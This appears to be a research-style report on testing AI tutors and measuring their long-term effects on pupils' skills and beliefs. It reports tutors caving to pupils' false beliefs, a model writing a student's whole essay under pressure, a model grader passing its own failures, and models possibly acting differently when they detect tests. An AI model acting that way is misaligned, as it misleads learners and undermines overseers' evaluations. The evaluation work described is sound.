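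Learning was the weakest of the 14 areas in ImpactBench. Models did what a good teacher would do in 45.9% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided bad teaching in only 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated university student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay.

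Each scenario had a version for a teenager and one for an adult. Models avoided harmful behavior 2.7 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults, but suggested small steps for teenagers to try alone 26.7 points less often. The second difference is based on only 30 conversations per age group. The researchers tested the models without any product's tutoring instructions or learning mode, so a company has to test its own finished tutor.

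### Giving in to a pupil's false belief

Some pupils press a tutor to agree with them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, use the term *pedagogical sycophancy* for cases where a tutor has reason to correct a false belief but, under this pressure, endorses the belief or becomes vague about it. A kind or cautious tone isn't a failure if the tutor still makes the correction.

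The researchers wrote 360 false beliefs across mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. In each conversation, the pupil states a belief, the tutor responds, the pupil pushes back, and the tutor responds again. Only the tutor's last response counts. The pupil can push back in three ways and with three levels of confidence, so each belief produces nine conversations, for a total of 3,240. The researchers held back 2,268 of these for the final test of two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded.

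Each model gave in about 14% of the time, but they had different weaknesses.

| How the pupil pushes back | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Uses advanced terms that don't fit the lesson, such as relativity in basic mechanics | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cites notes, a textbook or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks the tutor not to say she is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

A developer who looked only at the overall failure rate would treat the two models as equivalent, but one mostly needs training in correcting an upset pupil, and the other in returning to the level of the lesson. TUM's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from the researchers' university in Munich, recommends reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of pressure.

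The same two models also graded the replies. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies, although the researchers eventually classified 322 of them as failures. It also missed 200 of 210 failures by Claude that the researchers had reviewed, so it seems to have been lenient in general, not just toward its own replies. Claude flagged many more replies, and the researchers usually agreed with it when the two models disagreed.

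The graders could also be wrong when they agreed. The researchers checked 98 replies that both graders had passed and judged 10 to be failures. If that share holds for all replies that both graders passed, the true failure rate is about 23% instead of 14%.

The pupils and their beliefs were synthetic, so neither figure is an estimate of how often a tutor misleads real pupils. The study also did not measure whether pupils still hold a false belief a week after hearing the tutor endorse it.

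### A paired check for latent framing

Latent framing is harder to test for because every reply can be free of errors. The developer can look for it by requesting the same lesson for two pupils who differ in only one stated detail.

For example, two test pupils might both write, "I'm fifteen. What caused the Seattle General Strike, and was it justified?" The tutor's record says that one pupil's father organizes a union and the other's owns a factory. A third version doesn't mention the father. Other pairs can vary the pupil's religion, her first language, or an opinion she has already expressed. Everything else must stay the same, including her later messages, because different questions would produce different lessons anyway. The paired scenarios in ImpactBench changed the pupil's circumstances as well as her age, so Archiwaranguprok and colleagues do not attribute the differences they found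 to age alone.

The graders should not know which pupil received which lesson. Somebody therefore removes the detail and any reference to it, such as "Since your dad owns a factory", and shuffles the transcripts. Graders with opposing politics then record:

- how many considerations the tutor gave for each side, and which came first
- whether it left out a fact or an explanation
- loaded words, such as "fair" or "mob"
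- which opinions it challenged and which it praised.

Some differences are harmless, such as a factory example for one pupil or simpler words for another. The models that taught the Romanian Revolution would have failed this check because they left out an explanation, which is not a harmless difference.

A language model's replies also vary when the pupil's details stay the same, so the developer should send some requests twice, unchanged, to measure this random variation. Suppose the score is the percentage of considerations that favor the strikers, and the gap within a pair has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average gap over *n* pairs then has a 95% margin of error of about 2 × 20/√*n*, which is 4 points for 100 pairs and 2 points for 400.

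Those pairs should cover many topics, since 400 lessons on one strike would not show how the tutor handles capital punishment. The developer should also check each topic separately, because a tutor that flatters the union organizer's daughter about strikes and the factory owner's daughter about taxes could have an average gap of zero.

This check compares pupils with each other, so it cannot detect a slant that every pupil receives. GPT-4o's default history summaries would have passed it if they had leaned the same way for everyone. To find a shared slant, the developer can have people who disagree about the strike write a reference lesson together, and grade the tutor's lesson against it. The developer can also ask the tutor for the best case for each side, then see whether each side's supporters rate their own case as highly as the other side's supporters rate theirs.

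### No failures in 300 sessions

Some failures are serious but rare, such as telling a pupil to hide her use of the tutor from her parents. Suppose a developer runs 300 simulated sessions and finds no such failure. If the true failure rate per session is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so at the usual 95% level the developer can rule out a failure rate above about 1%, but not a lower one.

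Over 150 sessions a year, a pupil could therefore still experience up to 1.5 such failures on average. At that rate, nearly four in five pupils would experience at least one each year.

Dividing 3 by the number of test sessions without a failure gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the failure rate. To show that a pupil would meet fewer than one failure in ten years, or 1,500 sessions, the developer needs about 4,500 sessions without a failure. Even then, a developer with 100,000 pupils could have up to 10,000 failures a year, so it also needs a way for pupils and teachers to report them.

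The calculation assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean sessions rises from 1% to 2%. If it detects none, as happened when GPT-5.2 graded its own replies to pupils who pushed back, a clean result sets no limit.

The 300 sessions also have to be reasonably different from one another. Running ten scenarios 30 times each gives a good estimate for those ten situations but little information about an eleventh. The limit also applies only to pupils who behave like the simulated ones. If the simulated pupils push harder than real pupils do, the real failure rate is probably lower, but a real pupil may do something nobody thought to simulate.

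### Simulated learners do not form habits

A simulated pupil does not miss out on practice when the tutor solves an equation for her, and a pleasant session does not make her return to the tutor sooner. A developer could tell a model to play a girl who has used the tutor for three years and can no longer start an essay alone. But the model would be acting out the developer's idea of dependence, which would not show whether the tutor causes it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that simulated conversations cannot represent dependency, belief change or the loss of skills.

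Most research on AI tutors examines only their behavior. Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while 10 measured learning in people. Only one of those 10 tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

Simulation can still show whether the tutor itself changes as its record of a pupil grows, which tests of a first session might miss. The developer can run 150 sessions in a row with the memory switched on and check whether, by the end, the tutor gives answers sooner, praises more or repeats the pupil's opinions back to her. Running the same final lesson with an empty record would show how much of the change comes from the memory.

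Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Once real pupils use the tutor, the developer should grade a sample of their conversations in the same way, with proper consent and the names removed. A large gap between the two sets of scores would mean that the simulated pupils were unrealistic or that the model had detected the test.

A passing result applies only to the version tested. A developer who changes the tutor as often as Khan Academy does needs to rerun the tests automatically before each change reaches pupils. The developer also needs to keep some test scenarios out of development so that nobody tunes the tutor to pass them.

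## Measuring independence in learners over years

We can only measure a tutor's effect on learners by studying real learners, because tests before release show only how the tutor behaves. After three years of using a tutor, a school will have thousands of records of pupils working with it but few of the same pupils working alone.

### Existing skill and skill still forming

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes people who use AI to apply a skill they already have from people who are still forming the skill. The same person can be in both groups, depending on the subject. An accountant who already knows arithmetic mostly needs the finished spreadsheet, but a pupil's worksheet is useful only if she learns from doing it.

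Fan calls the resulting problem the *stock–formation gap*. AI companies have data on millions of conversations, but these come largely from skilled work and don't record what anyone can later do alone. Controlled experiments measure unaided ability, but usually in at most about a thousand people. The companies' data could therefore show rising output whether pupils were learning more or less than before.

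Assisted work can be a misleading measure of what students have learned. Fan cites an online learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. A teacher who saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought the students were doing better. The students were not randomized, so other changes in those years may have contributed to these results.

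Fan sorts the evidence by what the researchers assigned at random.

| Randomly assigned | Examples | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of help | The Turkish trial of ordinary and guarded GPT-4; a trial of different kinds of AI feedback with 329 students | Whether one kind of help works better than another |
| Access to AI, which people then used as they liked | 211 students, whose unaided scores rose by 0.27 SD; 120 students, among whom chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later | Whether access helps or harms, but not which way of using AI is responsible |
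| Nothing | 574,740 student conversations analyzed by Anthropic, of which about 47% were direct requests with little further engagement | How students use AI, but not what they learn |

Only three of the experiments in Fan's review assigned the kind of help at random. One of them mainly measured whether students revised their work, rather than whether they could do the next piece alone. No experiment assigned how much thinking learners did themselves, because researchers cannot make a pupil think about the hints they give her. A long-term study should therefore assign the kind of help at random and record what pupils do with it.

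Fan also examined the chats and grades of 181 university students. They scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams. But the exams differed from the assignments in format and stakes, so the gap does not measure how much the AI contributed. Researchers need closely matched problems on the same topic to compare work with and without the tutor.

### A three-year study, step by step

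The following study design is an illustration, and nobody has run it. It would start with eleven-year-olds and compare four versions of a tutor against a group that has no assigned tutor.

Half of the tutored pupils, chosen at random, get help that decreases as they improve, while the other half can get full solutions after any attempt. A second, separate random split determines which side's considerations come first in their lessons on a few contested questions. Because every tutored pupil takes part in both comparisons, the study needs about half as many of them as two separate experiments would. This works best if the kind of help does not change how much the order of considerations matters.

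The group without a tutor is necessary because all four versions might have the same effect. If each of them made pupils reluctant to start an essay alone, comparing the versions with one another would not reveal it.

Before the first lesson, pupils take unaided tests and answer questions about their opinions. The researchers should mix the contested questions in with many others so that pupils cannot easily tell which ones matter. A random tenth of the pupils should instead answer the opinion questions only at the end, in case answering early affects later answers.

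**Pupils should take tests at intervals without the tutor.** Fan recommends an immediate test, a delayed test and a test with new kinds of problem. Once a year, pupils should also learn a short topic alone from a textbook, to show whether they still need the tutor for new material.

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes an easy way to arrange a delayed test. The researchers added it as an extra-credit question to the final exam of a university programming course, taken on paper and under supervision about six weeks after the lesson. Students were coming to the exam anyway, although they could skip the question. The immediate test in the same trial was a take-home task that students could do with a chatbot, so a drop in scores between the two tests could reflect forgetting, the loss of AI help, or both.

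Once a year, the researchers should also withdraw the tutor for two weeks and test pupils on the first and last days. A pupil who does badly on the first day and well on the last was probably used to having help. If she still does badly on the last day, she more likely lacks the skill. The group without a tutor takes the same tests, which shows how much of any improvement comes from practice with the tests.

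Half of the tutored pupils, chosen at random, stop tutoring after the second year, and the rest continue for a third. Testing everyone for at least another year would show whether belief shifts fade and lost skills return after tutoring ends.

### A measure for each part of the standard

| Part of the standard | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can do the work without the tutor | Unaided tests; help requests per task | Tests choose the question for her; she may make fewer requests because she has given up or uses another chatbot |
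| The learner can give reasons and state the best objection | A short unaided essay containing both | Favors fluent writers, and pupils can learn a formula for it |
| The learner changes her view with the evidence | Change of opinion after strong or weak new evidence; readiness to contradict a mistaken tutor | Somebody has to decide which evidence is strong; the tutor has to make mistakes on purpose |
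| The learner would accept the influence if she saw how it worked | Whether she keeps the tutor's settings after seeing what they do | A tutor may have shaped the judgment she uses to approve of it |

Unaided tests are the most reliable of these measures, but they don't measure a learner's ability to decide what to ask. Fan suggests giving people a vague brief and seeing which problem they choose to work on. For example, a history teacher could give a class twenty documents about the end of the war with Japan and ask each pupil to write a question worth investigating and a plan for answering it. Fan presents the idea as a hypothesis, and researchers would first have to show that such a task measures something other than general ability in history.

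Help requests are easy to count, and a rising count can be an early warning, as it was in the chess experiment. The time before the first request is also informative. But harder topics lead to more requests, so researchers should compare pupils working on the same tasks. Pupils without a tutor leave no such records, and they may be asking their parents just as often.

Teachers grading the essays need to judge the reasons separately from the writing. A pupil who writes "some people disagree because of the cost" has stated an objection, but probably not the best one. Teachers can check by showing her objection to somebody who holds the opposing view and asking whether it is the one they would make.

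To measure how pupils respond to evidence, the researchers can give half of them a strong new piece of evidence and the other half a weak one. If the strong evidence moves opinions by 12 points on a 100-point scale and the weak evidence by 10, the pupils are mostly responding to being told something new. If the figures are 12 and 3, they are paying attention to the quality of the evidence. Fan also mentions testing whether people keep their views under counterargument, but this test alone cannot distinguish a pupil with good reasons from a stubborn one.

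The researchers measure how readily a pupil contradicts the tutor by having it make a few mistakes that she knows enough to catch, then comparing how often she accepts its right and wrong statements. A pupil who accepts 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones is hardly checking, since the difference is only 10 percentage points. One who accepts 85% and 25% is checking well. A pupil who rejects everything would catch every mistake, but her difference would be zero. The tutor must correct each planned mistake before the session ends, and pupils need to know in advance that some sessions will contain mistakes, which probably makes them more careful than usual.

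For the last part of the standard, researchers can use a questionnaire to ask whether the pupil accepts how the tutor chose her topics and hints, but a real choice is better evidence. After the explanation, she could keep the current settings or switch to a version that chooses differently. Because many people keep whatever setting they already have, half of the pupils should have to actively choose between the two.

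### When learners become more alike

A tutor can narrow the range of opinion in a population without moving the average. Suppose pupils rate how justified the Seattle General Strike was, out of 100. Half of the pupils without a tutor give it 30 and the other half give it 70, while half of the tutored pupils give it 40 and the other half give it 60. Both groups average 50, so comparing averages would show no difference, but the standard deviation is 20 without a tutor and 10 with one.

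Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, warn that standardized model output may reduce the variety of human knowledge, but they do not measure this effect. Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to track whether people's opinions converge as they keep using a model. A tutor trial could do this by comparing the spread of opinions in each group. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, about 800 pupils per group are enough to detect a spread 10% smaller.

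Essays can become more alike even when pupils reach opposite conclusions. Graders could list the considerations in each unaided essay and calculate the percentage that any two pupils have in common. If one pupil mentions four considerations and another mentions three, and two appear in both essays, the pair shares two of five distinct considerations, or 40%. Pairs from different schools are the most informative, because classmates also share a teacher. When pupils in distant towns open their essays with the same three points in the same order, the tutor is a likely cause.

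Greater similarity is sometimes good. Pupils should converge on the age of the earth, and their essays may share more considerations because more pupils have learned the important ones. People who disagree about the essay question should identify which considerations have disappeared from the tutored pupils' essays and judge whether any mattered.

### How many learners a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.10 SD in belief between two versions of a tutor. They use the conventional 5% level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions have the same effect. They also want 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of learners needed in each group is

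2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.10², or about 1,570.

The 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Halving the difference to be detected would quadruple the number of learners needed.

Recording beliefs at the start reduces the number of learners the study needs, because the researchers can subtract the part of the final answers that the earlier ones predict. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, the study needs 51% as many learners (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). The researchers then have to recruit extra learners to replace those who will drop out.

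| Assumptions | Learners per group |
|---|---|
| No measure of beliefs at the start | 1,570 |
| Starting beliefs correlated at 0.7 with final beliefs | 801 |
| The same, with 30% dropping out overall | 1,144 |
| The same, with 30% of those remaining dropping out in each of three years | 2,335 |
| Correlation of only 0.4, with 30% dropping out overall | 1,884 |

The last two rows matter most for a long study. A child's opinions at eleven may not predict her opinions at fourteen very well, and more families may move away with each extra year. If researchers assign whole classes, with 25 pupils in each taking the final test, and classmates' answers correlate at 0.05, the required sample rises from 1,144 to about 2,500. Fan similarly recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD, with thousands of learners.

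Even a study of this size would miss a real difference of 0.10 SD one time in five, so finding no statistically significant difference does not show that two versions have the same effect.

### A trial that lost almost a third of its pupils

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. After a first test, software randomly assigned 929 pupils either to a weekly half-hour activity on Medly or to half an hour of revision with any other materials. Four weeks later, the Medly group outscored the other by 0.33 standard deviations.

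Only 644 pupils took the final test, a loss of 30.7%. The Medly group lost 27.7% of its pupils and the comparison group lost 33.2%. In physics, the two groups together lost 38.2%. Random assignment had made the groups similar at the start, but it could not guarantee that the pupils who remained in each group were still similar.

The uneven loss of pupils could have made Medly's effect look larger or smaller than it was. If Medly kept some pupils in the trial who would otherwise have left, and caused none to leave, these extra pupils make up about 7.6% of the Medly group that took the final test. In the most pessimistic case, they were the group's highest scorers, and removing them would lower its average by about 0.15 SD and leave an effect of 0.18 SD. If they were the lowest scorers, removing them would raise the effect to 0.48 SD.

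Medly's apparent benefit survives this test, but an error of 0.15 SD is larger than the 0.10 SD difference in belief that a long-term study needs to detect. The same imbalance could produce a false belief shift or hide a real one, and recruiting more pupils would not reduce the error if the imbalance remained. Equal losses from both groups can also mislead, because pupils who disagree with a tutor might leave one group while bored pupils leave the other.

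Other weaknesses limit what this trial can show. Medly paid for it, and the final tests were not marked blind. An AI marked the answers first, and the pupils' own teachers, who could have known which pupils had used Medly, then checked them. Harrison and colleagues treat their result as provisional and want others to repeat it.

Losses like these are common. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the Sierra Leone trial lost 19% of its pupils in eight weeks, leaving 1,423 to analyze. To reduce losses, researchers can hold the tests during school hours, use exam results that schools already collect, and try harder to find a random sample of the pupils who left. If that sample resembles the pupils who stayed, dropout probably hasn't biased the results much.

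### Changing models, other chatbots and ethical limits

Harrison and colleagues call AI tutors a "moving intervention", because a tutor may have changed by the time anyone publishes a trial of it. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that her team chose chess partly because changes in the models make it hard to study long-term effects with ChatGPT.

In a three-year study, it is more practical to let the tutor change and record which version taught each session than to freeze one version. Researchers who froze it would end up studying a tutor that nobody else still uses, and their pupils would miss three years of improvements. When a new version arrives, researchers can give it to randomly chosen schools a term before the others to see whether the update itself makes a difference.

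Harrison and colleagues instead propose running many short randomized trials as a product develops and combining their results. This would give schools fairly current evidence on a month of revision. But if each trial follows different pupils for a month, the combined results cannot show what happens to a pupil over thirty months.

The comparison group will also use AI. In the GCSE trial, some of the comparison pupils revised with other digital platforms. In Estonia, between 64% and 90% of students were already using commercial tools for schoolwork, according to Apolitical. If a tutor shifts an opinion by 0.10 SD, and 80% of the comparison group uses a chatbot that shifts it equally far, the groups differ by only 0.02 SD. Detecting that difference takes 25 times as many learners as detecting a difference of 0.10 SD, or about 39,000 per group without a measure of starting beliefs.

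Comparing tutored pupils with pupils who have no assigned tutor is still useful to a school, because the school is choosing between buying a tutor and leaving pupils with the chatbots they already use. This outside chatbot use is less of a problem when researchers compare versions of a tutor, since nobody has to go without AI. Researchers should ask pupils in every group what other AI tools they use.

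Assigning children to different framings is the most sensitive part of the design. Researchers should use only lessons that a careful teacher might give anyway, and these should be accurate and cover every major consideration. They should not make any version as persuasive as possible, as researchers did in the experiments with adults, or vary lessons about religious faith. Disputes from distant history are safer topics than abortion, but pupils may care less about them, so the results may underestimate a tutor's influence on current issues. At the end, researchers should give every pupil the lesson in the other order and explain the study.

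In the GCSE trial, head teachers gave consent, because the activities were routine revision. Harrison and colleagues point out that requiring active consent from parents can bias which pupils take part. In a study of children's beliefs, researchers should ask parents and pupils anyway and accept a less representative sample. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that participants renew their consent during a long study instead of signing a single form. A girl whose parents enrolled her at eight could then decide for herself at twelve, and again at sixteen, whether to continue.

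### Studies under way

No study seems to be following AI-tutored children for several years and tracking both their unaided work and their beliefs. The closest is AI Leap, Estonia's national school program, which gives upper secondary students a ChatGPT-based app that asks questions before it helps. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* describes the program as a three-year pilot.

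The research component is shorter than the program. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) described a study of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 "over several months". OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* calls it a 12-month randomized trial. Apolitical reports that findings were due in 2026, but does not explain what the trial assigns at random. All students in the program got access to the app in late January, so the trial may be comparing versions of the app or different amounts of encouragement to use it.

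Low use could make any effect hard to detect. By March, 7,700 of the roughly 20,000 students had activated an account, and just under half of those, or fewer than one in five of all students, used it each week. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, drew on 33 interviews in five schools and found that use also varied greatly between schools. In some, people did not know how to create an account.

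OpenAI's measurement tools include software that finds and scores moments of learning in students' chats, with names removed. Other software tracks the same student's persistence and planning over time. Both mostly measure how students behave while using the AI. Standardized tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory could come closer to measuring independence, although students take them through ChatGPT. The published list covers motivation, persistence and recall, but not opinions or values.

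Estonia has its own reason to add a measure of learners' beliefs. An independent risk assessment commissioned by AI Leap lists 12 risks, including "value drift", the risk that an app controlled by a foreign company will convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which led the assessment, recommends reassessing the risks regularly.

The program also offers two opportunities for longer research. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), it expanded to basic schools in autumn 2026, but their younger pupils did not yet get the app. Researchers could record these pupils' skills and opinions before they reach upper secondary school, though the program's director says the pupils already use AI on a massive scale. The first students to complete the program will leave school by spring 2027,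 according to e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025*. Testing them a year later would show which of the program's effects last after students stop using the app.

*Early Exposure to AI Training and Students’ Educational Trajectories in Ethiopia* (2026) registers a randomized pilot in rural schools that is due to end in March 2027. The pilot lasts less than a year, but its organizers want to use it to design a larger trial.

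### Which results should lead to action

A school or developer should decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. The thresholds below are examples, consistent with the 0.1 SD limits proposed earlier for unaided work and belief shift.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A pupil's scores with the tutor rise for two terms, but her unaided scores on the same topics do not | Reduce help faster in that subject |
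| A pupil skips more problems, or her unaided scores fall, after the tutor reduces help | A teacher reviews her work and decides whether to restore some help |
| Pupils with one version score at least 0.1 SD lower on unaided tests than pupils with another, in two separate groups of pupils | Change to the better version |
| Opinions on a contested question differ by at least 0.1 SD between versions or from the group without a tutor, or their spread is at least 10% smaller than in that group | People with opposing views review the lessons, and the developer changes the tutor if they find a slant |
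| Tutored pupils remain at least 0.1 SD behind the group without a tutor after a change of version | Withdraw the tutor from that subject |
| The tutor encourages pupils to hide their use of it from adults | Suspend it at once |

A pupil may use a tutor often and learn a great deal, so heavy use is not a reason to withdraw it. Fan would look for lower unaided scores among pupils who let the AI do most of the thinking, with larger losses at heavier use and similar results in several places, and would also want support from a randomized experiment.

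Frequent testing produces false alarms. A developer that checks ten opinions a term, three terms a year, for three years makes 90 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, it should expect four or five apparent differences even if the tutor has no effect. Requiring the same difference to appear in a second group of pupils reduces the expected number to well below one. This delays the answer, which is acceptable for a small shift of opinion but not for a tutor that tells children to keep secrets.

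A single school cannot check for belief shift reliably. With 100 tutored pupils and 100 others, its estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.28 SD, almost three times the limit. A school should concentrate on unaided work, where a teacher can see how an individual pupil is doing and help. The developer or the education ministry should measure beliefs across many schools.

### Monitoring without surveillance

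Schools can keep individual records of skills and help requests, because teachers need to know which pupil can't solve equations alone. Nobody needs to know which pupil has changed her mind about capital punishment, so schools can collect opinions for groups only. This protects a pupil who doubts his family's religion, for example, and probably makes answers more honest.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random errors to each person's data before it leaves their device. In a simple version called *randomized response*, a pupil enters on her tablet whether she thinks the strike was justified, and the tablet secretly flips a virtual coin. On heads it sends her real answer, and on tails it sends yes or no at random. If 40% of pupils really think the strike was justified, about 45% of the recorded answers will be yes, with 20 percentage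 points coming from real answers and 25 from random ones. Researchers can recover the true share by doubling 45% and subtracting 50 percentage points.

A recorded yes raises the chance that a particular pupil thinks the strike was justified from 40% to 67%, so it is weak evidence about her. But with this protection, detecting a difference of five percentage points, about 0.10 SD for an evenly divided question, takes about four times as many pupils as asking directly, or roughly 6,300 per group. Without names, researchers also can't link a pupil's answers over time, so they can't use beliefs measured at the start to reduce the number of pupils needed.

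For this reason, a long-term trial has to keep linked records of opinions for pupils who agree to take part, while routine monitoring of everyone else can remain anonymous. Fan proposes that researchers control the linked records, not teachers who assign grades or anyone responsible for discipline. The researchers would delete the data after a fixed time, and nobody could use it for important decisions about an individual. Pupils could refuse without any effect on their schoolwork. Fan also wants checks on whether software misjudges the effort of pupils who have disabilities or speak several languages.

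Schools can also ask students about the tutor. Between March and May 2026, AI Leap and two Estonian youth organizations held group discussions with 950 students in 18 schools about how AI affects their learning and relationships, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026). The students most often stressed that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates. Such discussions can reveal problems that no questionnaire covers, without anyone having to read students' chats. But students may hold back in front of classmates, and may not have noticed gradual changes in their own opinions.
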